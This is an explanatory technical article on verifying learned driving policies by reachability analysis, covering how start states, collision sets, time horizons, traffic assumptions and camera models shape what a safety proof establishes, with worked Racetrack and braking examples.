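# Choosing safety properties and start states when verifying learned driving policies by reachability

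## What a reachability check of a driving policy takes in and gives back

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for computing which states a system can enter from a given set of starting states. Computer scientists have long used it to prove, for example, that a concurrent program never deadlocks. More recently, researchers have applied it to cars, drones and other machines controlled by neural networks. For a car, the central question is whether the network can bring it from a situation in the start set to one in the unsafe set, which usually consists of collisions.

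People choose the start states and the unsafe states, and the result can change with those choices. The same network may keep a car on the road whenever it starts from rest but crash it when it starts out moving fast. A claim such as "this controller is verified safe" therefore has no definite meaning unless the reader knows which start states and unsafe states the check used.

Reachability checks address a limit of test drives, whether simulated or real. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT*, a paper on verifying neural network controllers, that testing helps to find undesirable behaviour but cannot prove that none remains, since it may miss rare and catastrophic failures. A reachability proof can rule out such failures, but only for the mathematical model of the car and its surroundings used in the computation.

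### Racetrack and the closed loop

Most of the ideas can be illustrated with Racetrack, a small driving game that researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. The track is a map of square cells, some of which are walls. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the rules. The car begins at a random cell of the start line with zero velocity. At every step it can speed up, hold its velocity or slow down, separately in the horizontal and vertical directions, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible accelerations. It then travels in a straight line to a new cell. The player loses if the new cell is a wall or lies off the map, or if the line to it passes through a wall. The player wins if the car stops on the goal line or drives through it.

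Four whole numbers describe everything about the car that matters: two for its position p and two for its velocity v. Together they form the state. An acceleration a adds −1, 0 or +1 to each velocity component, and the new velocity then moves the car:

v′ = v + a,  p′ = p + v′

A car at cell (5, 3) with velocity (2, 0) that speeds up horizontally thus has velocity (3, 0) and lands on cell (8, 3). This update rule is the vehicle model, f. A policy, usually written π, maps each state to an action, here one of the nine accelerations. Together, the policy and the model turn a state s into the next state f(s, π(s)), and the process repeats from there. Engineers call this combination the closed loop. It has no steering input from outside, so once the policy is fixed, the start state and any chance events in the surroundings determine everything that follows.

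Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, tested a method for checking such a loop when the policy is a neural network, using Racetrack on a map of 35 by 12 cells. They trained four networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 24, 32 or 64 neurons, with Q-learning, which estimates from rewards how good each action is in each state. In the version of the game they started from, an acceleration can fail with a set probability. They set this probability to zero, so every state had exactly one successor. Their 1,000 random start states were all solvable, meaning that at least one policy could bring the car to the goal from there. They studied how the computing time grew and did not report whether the four networks were safe.

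### The question in formal terms

Vinzent and Hoffmann's later paper, *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (2024), describes the system by a set T of permitted transitions. Each transition is a triple (s, a, s′), meaning that action a in state s can lead to state s′. The same state and action may appear in several triples with different outcomes, so the definition also allows for chance and for surroundings that can behave in more than one way.

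Two formulas over the state variables then pick out the sets. The start condition φ₀ is true in exactly the start states, and the unsafety condition φᵤ is true in exactly the unsafe ones. In Racetrack, φ₀ could be "the car is on the start line and both velocity components are zero", and φᵤ could be "the car's cell is a wall". The pair (φ₀, φᵤ) is the safety property. A policy π is unsafe with respect to it if there is a path of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ such that

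- s₀ satisfies φ₀,
- sₙ satisfies φᵤ, and
- for every i from 0 to n − 1, the triple (sᵢ, π(sᵢ), sᵢ₊₁) belongs to T.

The policy is safe if no path leads from a start state to a state that satisfies the unsafe condition φᵤ. Any such path is a counterexample, whatever its length. A start state that already satisfies φᵤ is a counterexample of length zero, so it is worth checking that the start and unsafe conditions do not overlap. Many tools work with a time limit. Sidrane and colleagues, for instance, prove statements such as "the condition holds at every one of the first 10 steps", which does not show whether it holds at step 11.

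Under this definition, a single path to an unsafe state refutes safety, but a proof must rule out every such path. Anyone can check a refutation by replaying the path in the model and seeing the car hit the wall, however the path was found. In the 2021 paper, Vinzent and Hoffmann trace the difficulty of a proof, apart from the network itself, to two sources. One is the number of start states, which can be enormous when a short formula describes them. The other is the number of states the car can reach from a single start state when an action has several possible outcomes. If each acceleration may either work or fail, ten steps allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different paths from one start state, and a proof must cover them all. On a real road, other drivers add outcomes in the same way, and the proof must cover everything the model permits them to do.

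Some methods only search for a counterexample, which is easier than proving safety. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification. It can skip most of the start set and needs fewer assumptions about the network and the vehicle, so it scales better to realistic systems, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the policy is safe.

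Statistical model checking estimates from sampled runs how likely a property is to hold, and bounds the error of that estimate. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) covers a version that Gros and colleagues evaluated on a simplified Racetrack game by running the network many times inside an executable model of the game. The method works well when accelerations fail at random, but poorly for a large start set because, as Vinzent and Hoffmann note, the user has to list the start states one by one.

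The definition also doesn't require the car to get anywhere, so a policy that never leaves the start line is safe. In the 2024 paper, Vinzent and Hoffmann describe a less obvious version of this problem. Their earlier method let a network select actions that were impossible in the current state, which ended the run, so a policy could count as safe because it had stalled. They compared allowing impossible actions with ruling them out on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame. With the same weights, one network with 32 neurons per layer was safe when it could select impossible moves but unsafe when restricted to possible ones.

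### Searching forward and backward

The most direct way to answer the question is to follow the closed loop from φ₀. The program keeps a list of states to examine, which initially holds every start state, and a record of the states it has already met. It takes a state from the list and tests whether it satisfies φᵤ. If it does, the program stops and returns the path that led there. Otherwise, the program evaluates the network on the state, applies the vehicle model to the resulting action, and adds each successor to the list unless the record already contains it. If the list becomes empty, the record holds exactly the reachable set, which is every state the closed loop can enter from the start set, and the policy is safe because none of these states satisfies φᵤ.

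The program records the states it has already reached, which lets a finite computation cover paths of unlimited length. A car that circles the track forever soon returns to a recorded state, and from then on its path adds no new states.

This procedure works without any refinement on a small grid. The 35 by 12 map has 420 cells. If each velocity component could take, say, eleven values, there would be 420 × 121 = 50,820 states, and an ordinary computer could examine every one. Racetrack is interesting as a test bed for methods needed on other problems, where each additional variable multiplies the number of states, or where position and speed vary continuously and the states can't be listed.

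Those methods move whole groups of states at once. Policy predicate abstraction, developed by Vinzent and Hoffmann, groups states by yes-or-no conditions such as "the horizontal position is at least 7". Each group is called an abstract state. The search runs over abstract states in the same order as before, but to find the successors of a group A, the program uses a constraint solver to check whether A contains a state in which the network selects acceleration a and from which the car lands in group B. For continuous variables, the usual procedure computes a region for each time step. Starting with the region that contains the car at step k, it works out which actions the network can produce anywhere in that region and applies the vehicle model to get the region for step k + 1. The policy is safe up to step k if none of the regions up to that step overlaps the unsafe set.

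Backward search starts from the unsafe states. It finds all states from which the closed loop enters them in one step, then all states that lead to those, and continues until it finds no more. The policy is safe if the resulting set contains no start state. In Racetrack the backward step is easy to write down. A car that has just arrived at cell p′ with velocity v′ must have come from cell p′ − v′, and its earlier velocity was v′ − a for one of the nine accelerations a. Of these nine candidates, the program keeps those for which the policy selects the corresponding a. The step is harder with a large network and continuous variables, since it requires finding all inputs that produce a given output. Manganaris and colleagues observe that a forward set is mainly useful for checking the system from one particular worst-case start set, whereas a backward set shows in general from which states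 safety is guaranteed and from which it is not. Backward search is therefore more useful to someone who has not yet chosen a start set.

### Over-approximation and the undecided result

A program that works with groups or regions of states rarely computes the reachable set exactly, because the exact set tends to have a complicated outline and its description grows with every step. Most tools instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, then neither does the exact reachable set, however many extra states the tool added.

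The model must contain all the real behaviour, which is a stricter demand than being close to it. Sidrane and colleagues criticise methods that replace the equations of motion with a model fitted to data. Such a model may be very accurate on average, but it neither contains all the real behaviour nor is contained in it, so finding no counterexamples in the model does not support a sound conclusion about the original system.

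When the over-approximated set overlaps the unsafe set, the policy may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the approximation added and the car can't enter. A path that exists only in the over-approximation is called a spurious counterexample.

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) give a clear example of this in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*. Their system, which was not a car, had two state variables and alternated between two sets of randomly generated equations. Its controller was a network with four hidden neurons and random weights. The start set was the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1, and the unsafe set was the square in which both lie between 3 and 5. They could have computed the reachable set exactly, as a collection of flat-sided shapes called polytopes, but the number of polytopes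 rises rapidly with the number of steps. So at each step they replaced the collection with its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all of it.

Over the first five steps, the computed set stayed clear of the unsafe square, which proved the system safe for that period. Over ten steps, the computed set overlapped the square. Xiang and colleagues also simulated 400 trajectories from a grid of points in the start set. None of the trajectories entered the square, but they still correctly called the ten-step result "uncertain". The simulated trajectories give a lower bound on the reachable set, since the system certainly visits those points, and the computed set gives an upper bound. Part of the unsafe square lay between these bounds, so the true reachable set could still overlap it.

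A check can therefore end in three ways:

| What the tool finds | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The over-approximation contains no unsafe state | Proven safe | No start state leads to an unsafe state in the model, within the time limit if there is one |
| A path to an unsafe state that the policy really follows in the model | Proven unsafe | At least one start state leads to an unsafe state |
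| The over-approximation contains an unsafe state, but nobody has found a real path to it | Undecided | Nothing either way |

An undecided result need not be final. In the approach that Vinzent and Hoffmann describe in 2024, the program tests whether the suspicious path has a real counterpart under the policy. If it has none, the program splits the abstract states more finely to remove the spurious path, then searches again. It repeats this until it finds a proof or a genuine counterexample, or runs out of time or memory. With a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes, several of the larger problems in their experiments, which involved stacking blocks, stayed undecided. An undecided entry in a table of results reflects the limits of the tool and the computer, and is not evidence for or against the policy.

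### Single decisions and the closed loop

Much published work on the safety of neural network policies addresses a narrower question than the one defined above. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right. Its network receives distance readings and gives each action a score. The property is that the network never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if sensor noise shifts the readings slightly. A verifier can check this without a vehicle model. It needs the network, a small box of possible readings around the nominal ones, and the requirement that within this box the score for left or right always exceeds the score for forward.

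The check covers only one decision, so any general-purpose verifier for neural networks can do it, which is a great practical advantage. But it is also limited because it doesn't consider the robot's next situation. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can behave robustly at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors compound.

A policy can make a crash unavoidable even if each of its decisions so far has obeyed a rule against hitting walls. Suppose a car in a straight Racetrack corridor is at cell 0 with a speed of 3, and a wall fills every cell from 10 onwards, across the full width of the corridor. The rule is "never select an acceleration that brings the car into a wall on this move". A policy that holds its speed takes the car to cells 3, 6 and 9, and all three decisions obey the rule. But at cell 9, even the hardest braking only reduces the speed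 to 2, which puts the car at cell 11, inside the wall. The decision at cell 6 made the crash unavoidable, because if the policy had started braking there, the car would have moved two cells, then one, and stopped at cell 9.

One could repair the rule by forbidding the car to enter any state where it has too little room to stop, which in this corridor means fewer than v(v − 1)/2 free cells ahead at speed v. This would keep the car safe forever if it starts in a state that meets the condition. The repaired rule still applies to single decisions, but writing it requires working out the braking distance, which means reasoning about the closed loop. Methods based on barrier functions, which Manganaris and colleagues survey alongside reachability, automatically look for conditions of this type, which define a boundary in the state space that the closed loop never crosses from the safe side.

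A network can also fail the single-decision check in a position that the robot never reaches under the network's control. For example, the network might select "forward" with an obstacle right in front of the robot, although the robot always turns away before getting that close. This counts as a fault only if something else, such as a sudden push or a human driver handing over the wheel, could put the robot in that position. If so, the position belongs in the start set.

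Tools that check single decisions are currently far ahead of tools that check many steps. Marzari and colleagues describe the single-decision tools as the most mature class, and only three entries in their table of methods reason over more than one step, two of them with probabilistic guarantees. The table omits OVERT and policy predicate abstraction, but the imbalance is real. Marzari and colleagues also report that checks over many steps have no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare results between tools.

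Manganaris and colleagues, writing about robotics, reach a similar view. Methods that propagate regions step by step have succeeded mostly in small simulated settings, such as quadrotors and simplified autonomous cars, and they need accurate models of a particular form. Many tools accept only fairly shallow networks with piecewise-linear neurons. Work on verifying transformers and diffusion models, which robot policies increasingly use, has just begun.

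## Deciding which states count as a collision

Before a program can check that a car never collides, the unsafety condition φᵤ has to be written as a formula over the model's variables. These usually describe a single reference point on the car, such as its centre. Whoever writes the formula must decide how far the bodywork extends around that point, whether leaving the road counts as a collision, at which moments to test for contact, how long to keep testing, and how other road users may move. Any of these decisions can change the verification result for the same policy.

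### The shape of the car and the edge of the road

The Racetrack car fits inside one cell, so the program only has to check that cell against a list of walls. A real car touches a wall well before its centre reaches it. A common remedy is to enlarge the obstacles by the shape of the car and still treat the car as a point.

The outline turns with the car, however, which makes an exact formula awkward. Replacing the car with the smallest disc that covers it avoids this problem, because a disc looks the same from every direction, but the disc can be too large for a narrow lane. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, its radius is √(2.25² + 0.9²) ≈ 2.42 m. In a lane 3.5 m wide with a barrier on each side, the centre of the car is never more than 1.75 m from the nearer barrier, so every position in the lane would count as a collision. Three discs in a row, each covering a third of the car's length,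 need a radius of only about 1.17 m, so a car in the middle of the lane does not count as colliding. The formula then has three distance conditions instead of one, and it must include the car's heading to locate the discs.

Many experiments avoid the problem by choosing a task in which one number is enough to define a collision. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and the unsafe set is d ≤ 0. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses a small racing car in a hallway and requires its distance to the walls to stay above a fixed threshold, which can allow for half the car's width.

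Whether leaving the road counts as a collision is a separate decision, because a car can leave the road without hitting anything. In Racetrack, driving off the map counts as a crash. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Verification* project lists both lane departures and vehicle collisions as violations. If φᵤ includes both collisions and leaving the road, the check treats them as equally bad, so a policy that swerves onto an empty hard shoulder to avoid a stopped lorry counts as unsafe.

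The definition also depends on which point on the vehicle is compared with the edge. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) checked whether a taxiing aircraft stays on a runway, and counted a state as a failure when the aircraft's position was more than 10 m from the centre line. The runway ends at 10 m, but the condition applies to only one point on the aircraft, so a state at 9.9 m counts as safe even if a wheel is already on the grass.

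### Contact between two steps

Suppose a Racetrack car is at cell 10 of a straight corridor, a wall fills cell 12, and the car's new velocity is 5. The car lands on cell 15. A program that checks only end positions finds no wall there and reports no crash, even though the car passed through the wall. The full rules of the game count this as a crash.

In their 2021 experiment, Vinzent and Hoffmann deliberately checked only end positions for collisions. They wanted to measure the computation needed to analyse the network, and a simpler collision test kept other computation out of the measurement. The simplification hardly affects their conclusions, because they did not report whether their networks were safe. But it would matter to anyone who used the same model to decide whether a policy is safe. A proof would show only that the car never lands on a wall, and the policy might still drive through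 walls on every run. A counterexample would remain valid under the full rules, because its path ends on a wall, and passing through another wall on the way would only mean that the car crashed earlier.

How much an end-point check misses depends on the car's speed and the thickness of the walls. In a corridor, a car that moves v cells per step can jump a wall up to v − 1 cells thick, so at a speed of 1 it can't jump any. In the braking task of Akinwande and colleagues, the car can't jump the unsafe set at any speed, because the set d ≤ 0 has no far side. Their policy acts 20 times a second, so at 30 m/s the car covers 1.5 m between two actions. That time step would be too coarse if the unsafe set were a pedestrian half a metre across.

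Checking the whole path raises a technical difficulty because φᵤ describes individual states, while driving through a wall happens between two states. In Racetrack, the last move can be reconstructed from the position and velocity, but this fails for start states. Vinzent and Hoffmann's random start states had varying velocities, so a car that began at cell 15 with velocity 5 would count as unsafe because of a move it never made. A cleaner solution is to add a yes-or-no variable, "crashed", which the vehicle model sets to yes whenever the line of travel meets a wall. The unsafety condition is then that "crashed" is yes.

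When time is continuous, the program has to bound where the car can be between two actions. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, describe the standard setting, in which the policy selects an action every δ seconds and the system holds it constant in between. For a set of states S at the start of a step, they distinguish two sets:

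- Reach^δ(S), the states the system can be in when the step ends, and
- Reach^[0,δ](S), the states it can be in at any moment during the step.

If a car starts between 0 and 1 m along a road and travels at 30 m/s for 0.1 seconds, it ends the step between 3 and 4 m, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 4 m during the step. An obstacle at 2 m lies only in the larger range. The program therefore compares the larger range with the unsafe set, but starts the next step from the 3 to 4 m range, because the policy selects its next action at the end of the step.

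Usually, neither set has an exact formula. Many tools enclose both with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the start state and the time, plus an interval large enough to contain the polynomial's error. Setting the time to δ encloses the first set, and letting it range from 0 to δ encloses the second. The intervals can grow quickly. In a two-variable example that Tian and colleagues ran with an existing tool, the interval for the network's output was ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth, although the start region was 0.2 wide in each variable. They avoid this source of error by training networks with an extra layer that maps all states in a small box to the same input. The network then selects one action for the whole box, so the program only has to enclose the motion.

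### Safety margins

A cruder way to cover the time between two steps is to add a safety margin, which enlarges the unsafe set by a fixed distance in every direction. A car that touches an obstacle during a step is within half a step's travel of it at either the start or the end of that step. At 30 m/s and 20 actions a second, that distance is 0.75 m, so an end-point check with a 0.75 m margin misses no contact. In the corridor, half of a five-cell step is 2.5 cells, which makes cells 10 to 14 unsafe. The check now catches the jump over cell 12, but it also reports a car parked harmlessly at cell 10.

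Margins around obstacles also absorb errors in the model and the sensors. If the real car always stays within ε of the modelled car, and the modelled car always stays more than ε away from every obstacle, then the real car never hits an obstacle. A position error of a few centimetres can make the policy choose a different action, which drives the two cars further apart, so ε has to bound the distance between them over the whole run. Bounding the error of a single step, or the average error over test drives, is not enough.

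One can also model the errors directly. A method from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute computes all states a car can reach given bounds on its start state, disturbances and sensor noise. It detects any deviation within these bounds that would take the car out of its lane, even if the planned path stays inside. It runs faster than real time, so a car can check a manoeuvre before completing it. The method should waste less space than a uniform margin, because the computed set is wide only where errors can build up.

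Adding a margin makes some harmless driving count as unsafe. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks a braking policy that must never hit the vehicle in front and must end up no more than 3.5 m behind it. With a 1 m margin, the permitted stopping zone shrinks from 3.5 m to 2.5 m, and a policy that stops 80 cm behind the other vehicle fails without touching it. A proof of safety with a margin still holds without one, because the larger unsafe set contains the smaller. A counterexample, however, has to be replayed against the vehicles' true outlines. If the car only entered the margin, we still don't know whether the policy can cause real contact.

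### Finite and unlimited horizons

Geng and colleagues check their braking policy over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds of driving. Such a proof doesn't cover anything that happens afterwards, including crashes that are already certain when the two seconds end. The corridor car that starts at a speed of 3 and never brakes passes a three-step check but hits the wall on its fourth move. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that guarantees measured in seconds are often too weak for real use, since cruise control, for example, has to be safe however long the trip is.

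A finite horizon is enough when the task is certain to end within it. In the emergency braking model of Akinwande and colleagues, the car loses at least 2.53 m/s of speed every second, even if the policy never brakes. From the highest start speed of 30 m/s, it therefore stops within 238 steps of 0.05 seconds, which is exactly the horizon they use. A car that has stopped short of the obstacle can't hit it later, so in this model their 11.9-second proof holds for all time.

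Most driving has no such end, so a proof for all time needs an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. The set must contain every start state and no unsafe state, and from each state in it, the policy must lead to another state in it. The car then starts in the set and remains there after every step, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The braking-distance rule for the corridor describes such a set if the policy brakes whenever holding its speed would break the rule.

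A backward search from the unsafe states can find an invariant. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and searched backward from the cells beyond the runway's edge, marking each cell the search reached. The cells left unmarked form an invariant, because none of them leads to a marked cell. Most of the marked cells on the runway lay near its edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. Because the analysis over-approximates the motion, it can't prove that an aircraft in these cells would leave the runway, though it probably has no time to turn.

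Teuber and colleagues take the invariant from control theory instead. They begin with a rule specifying which actions are permitted in each state, and use a theorem prover to show that any controller following the rule stays within the invariant. They then check that the network selects only permitted actions everywhere in the invariant. This check concerns single decisions, which mature tools can handle, but only under linear conditions. Physical motion usually leads to nonlinear conditions, so they had to extend the tools. Their proofs have no time limit, but hold only while the surroundings behave as the model assumes. In their cruise control example, the model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed forever.

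### What other road users may do

The simplest assumption about traffic fixes the other vehicle's motion in advance, for example at a constant speed. The second option is a bounded worst case, where the other driver may do anything within stated limits. The third is to assign probabilities to what the driver may do.

For the worst case, the program runs a reachability analysis of the other vehicle as well. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) gives the usual formulas. Let Rᵢ be the set of states the other vehicle can be in after i steps, starting from its measured state, and Oᵢ the area it can cover:

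Rᵢ = (A Rᵢ₋₁ ⊕ B U) ∩ X,  Oᵢ = positions(Rᵢ) ⊕ outline

The matrices A and B describe how the vehicle moves, U is the set of actions its driver may take, and X is the set of admissible states, such as those below a speed limit. The sign ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other, so the second formula places the vehicle's outline at each position the vehicle can reach.

These areas grow fast, and in dense traffic they soon leave no safe place. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s² will have moved between 16 and 21.5 m after one second, and between 25 and 73.5 m after three. With the car's own length included, the policy then has to avoid more than 50 m of road.

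Researchers have therefore looked for defensible ways to shrink the sets. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) removes behaviour that traffic rules forbid, such as overtaking where a sign prohibits it. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes manoeuvres and a reachability analysis checks them. The system guarantees freedom from collisions for every behaviour of other road users that is consistent with the assumed rules and model, so the guarantee does not cover drivers who break the rules. Blame-based properties go further and include the distinction between following and breaking the rules in the definition of unsafe.

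Other methods learn the limits from data. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates a vehicle's set of actions from its observed motion, and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) predicts a pedestrian's movements from recorded tracks of people behaving similarly. These sets are smaller, but a driver who has been cruising gently can still brake hard, and a proof based on an estimated set covers that only if the set includes hard braking.

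Assumptions about how other cars behave can determine whether a policy counts as safe. Suppose the policy follows another car at 20 m/s with a gap of 15 m. If the car in front is assumed to hold its speed, the gap never changes and the policy is safe. If that car may brake at 8 m/s², it can stop within 25 m. The following car, braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second, needs about 43.3 m, so a collision is possible at any gap under 18.3 m, including this one. Under a probabilistic model, the result depends on how often drivers brake that hard. If this happens on one trip in 10,000, and the policy avoids a collision whenever the braking is gentler, the probability of a collision is at most 1 in 10,000 per trip.

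With the policy and everything else in the model unchanged, proofs carry over as follows:

| Proof under | Holds for a fixed motion? | Holds for the bounded worst case? | Holds for a probabilistic model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed motion | Yes, for that motion | No | No |
| Bounded worst case | Yes, if the motion is within the limits | Yes, for the same or tighter limits | Yes, and the collision probability is at most the probability that someone exceeds the limits |
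| Probability of collision at most ε | Only if that exact motion has a probability above ε | Only if every permitted behaviour has a probability above ε | Yes, for the same probabilities |

The worst case is the most useful assumption when a proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the counterexample may depend on a manoeuvre that hardly anyone makes, and a probabilistic analysis can show how much this matters. Such an analysis can produce either a proven bound or an estimate. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) compares over-approximated collision probabilities with those from random simulations, for neural networks that help aircraft avoid each other. Only the over-approximated probabilities guarantee anything about the network. *Density-based Stochastic Reachability Computation for Occupancy Prediction in Automated Driving* (2020) calculates where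 other vehicles on a highway are likely to be, which a planner can use instead of a hard boundary.

### When the policy sees images

The unsafe set is defined by positions, but a camera-based policy selects its actions from pixels. To follow the closed loop, the program needs a description of the images the camera could produce at each position.

*Case Study* (2019) describes the verification of a small racing car in a hallway with right-angle turns. A network steers the car using only measurements from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The model calculates these measurements from the position of the car and the walls. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) recounts later work on the same kind of car, in which researchers verified several controllers as safe in simulation and then ran them in a similar real hallway. Metallic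 surfaces reflected some of the beams, so the measurements showed false gaps in the walls. Covering the surfaces significantly reduced the number of accidents. A wider safety margin is a poor defence against such errors, because a false gap in a wall is a large error in distance.

No comparable formula exists for a camera. In 2021, Katz and colleagues proposed learning one with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that resemble a given collection. They trained theirs on 10,000 simulated views of a runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two random numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing methods for low-dimensional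 states apply.

The proof covers the images that the GAN can produce, which may differ from those the camera will take. To see how much they differ, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image the GAN could generate to each training image. The search showed that one version of the GAN, which they rejected, left out large parts of the centre line. The test is sensible, but it can't reveal conditions missing from the training images, which came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

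Later work has addressed the looseness of the computed sets and the quality of the images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) merges several control steps into one large network, so that the program over-approximates less often. On a greyscale version of the emergency braking task, this still left 38% of the start region undecided. Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the GAN's random inputs. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range is realistic, and a wide range admits images that no camera would take. They instead trained a model that produces exactly one image per state. In their four tests, the bounds on how well the policy met its property were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

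A model with one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. Akinwande and colleagues include some of this variation by giving their model for colour images one extra physical input, the height of the sun, which can range from 0 to 90 degrees. They divided the start region into 10,000 cells and proved 4,677 of them safe. In another 3,498 they found a start state that leads to a collision. The remaining 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because they had not yet been analysed. The proofs allow the sun to jump to a new height at every step, so they cover more changes in lighting than can really happen. They don't cover rain or fog, and they apply to a simpler image-processing network than the one in the original benchmark.

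This is clear progress, because we can now state which lighting conditions a proof covers. However, Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their model on images from a driving simulator, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the real camera it replaces. They can measure how closely the images match on average, but a safety margin would require a bound on how far a mismatch could move the car.

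## Properties other than the absence of collisions

"Never collide" is inadequate as a safety property because a car that never moves satisfies it, and a car that is driven perfectly can violate it if someone else runs into it. Researchers address the first problem by also requiring the car to reach a goal, and the second by restricting the unsafe set to collisions the car could reasonably have prevented.

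### Reaching the goal

A reach-avoid property adds a set of goal states to the start set and the unsafe set. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, under which a path satisfies the property if it enters the goal set at some step t and contains no unsafe state up to and including step t. The paper's driving example is a car that has to reach its destination without leaving its lane. A car that stays parked or circles the track forever fails because it never reaches the destination.

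The definition ignores everything after step t. This does not matter in Racetrack, where the game ends at the goal line, but on a road a car could pass its goal so fast that it crashes at the next bend. One remedy is to count a state as a goal state only if the car has stopped there.

Progress, meaning that the car eventually reaches its goal, is harder to refute than safety. A path on which the car hits a wall refutes safety, because nothing the car does later can undo the crash. A car that has not yet reached the goal might reach it at the next step, so only an infinite path can refute progress, and it is impossible to replay such a path in full.

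In a small deterministic model, a repeated state proves that a car will never reach the goal, because a car that returns to an earlier state without arriving will go round the same loop forever. In a Racetrack model with 50,820 states, a car that has not arrived after 50,820 steps must have repeated a state. In a continuous model, however, a car can fail to reach the goal without ever repeating a state. For example, it might start 8 m from the goal and halve the remaining distance at every step.

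If the car must reach its goal by a deadline, a finite path can again refute the property. With a deadline of 200 steps, any 200-step path that doesn't reach the goal is a counterexample. Whoever sets the deadline must justify it, because a policy that needs 201 steps fails.

A proof that a robot eventually reaches its goal, with no deadline, needs a measure of progress that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step and can't go below zero. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses such a measure for a robot driving to a waypoint. If the robot can get there in n control cycles at its current speed, after one cycle it must need at most n − 1. To let the robot stop inside it, the goal region must also be longer than Vε + V²/(2b), where V is the approach speed, ε the reaction time and b the braking deceleration.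 This is 1.5 m at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s².

The controller they study permits several accelerations in most states. They prove that no run overshoots the goal region, but only that at least one run enters it. A safety proof that covers every permitted choice also covers a neural network that selects among those choices. The progress proof does not cover the network, which might always select the permitted option of standing still. A learned policy therefore needs its own proof of progress.

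Other road users can also make progress impossible. Mitsch and colleagues point out that an obstacle could move to block each new route the robot tries, in which case no policy could guarantee arrival. A proof of progress therefore has to restrict what others may do. In their intersection model, the crossing vehicle must keep above a minimum speed, so it can't stop in the robot's way. Mitsch and colleagues consider a proof of safety combined with tests of progress sufficient for many practical purposes. This division seems sensible for cars, since occasionally getting stuck is much less dangerous than occasionally crashing.

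### Coming to rest before contact

Passive safety requires the car to be at rest before anything touches it. Mitsch and colleagues take the idea from work by Maček and colleagues and formalize it as the condition that the robot's distance to every obstacle is greater than zero whenever its speed is not zero. The unsafe set contains the states in which the car is moving and touching something. This is still a condition on single states, so an ordinary reachability tool can handle it.

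Passive safety allows any collision in which the car is standing still, such as when another driver runs into it at a red light. It assumes only that obstacles never exceed a known speed V. If everyone on the road satisfied passive safety, there would be no collisions, because two vehicles at rest can't run into each other.

A car may continue to accelerate only if its distance to the obstacle exceeds

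v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Here v is the car's speed, b its braking, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the car brakes. The third allows for one decision interval in which the car still accelerates, including the extra braking this requires. A car moving through a car park at 5 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, needs a distance of 3.2 m to a stationary obstacle, but 8.9 m to one that may approach at 5 m/s.

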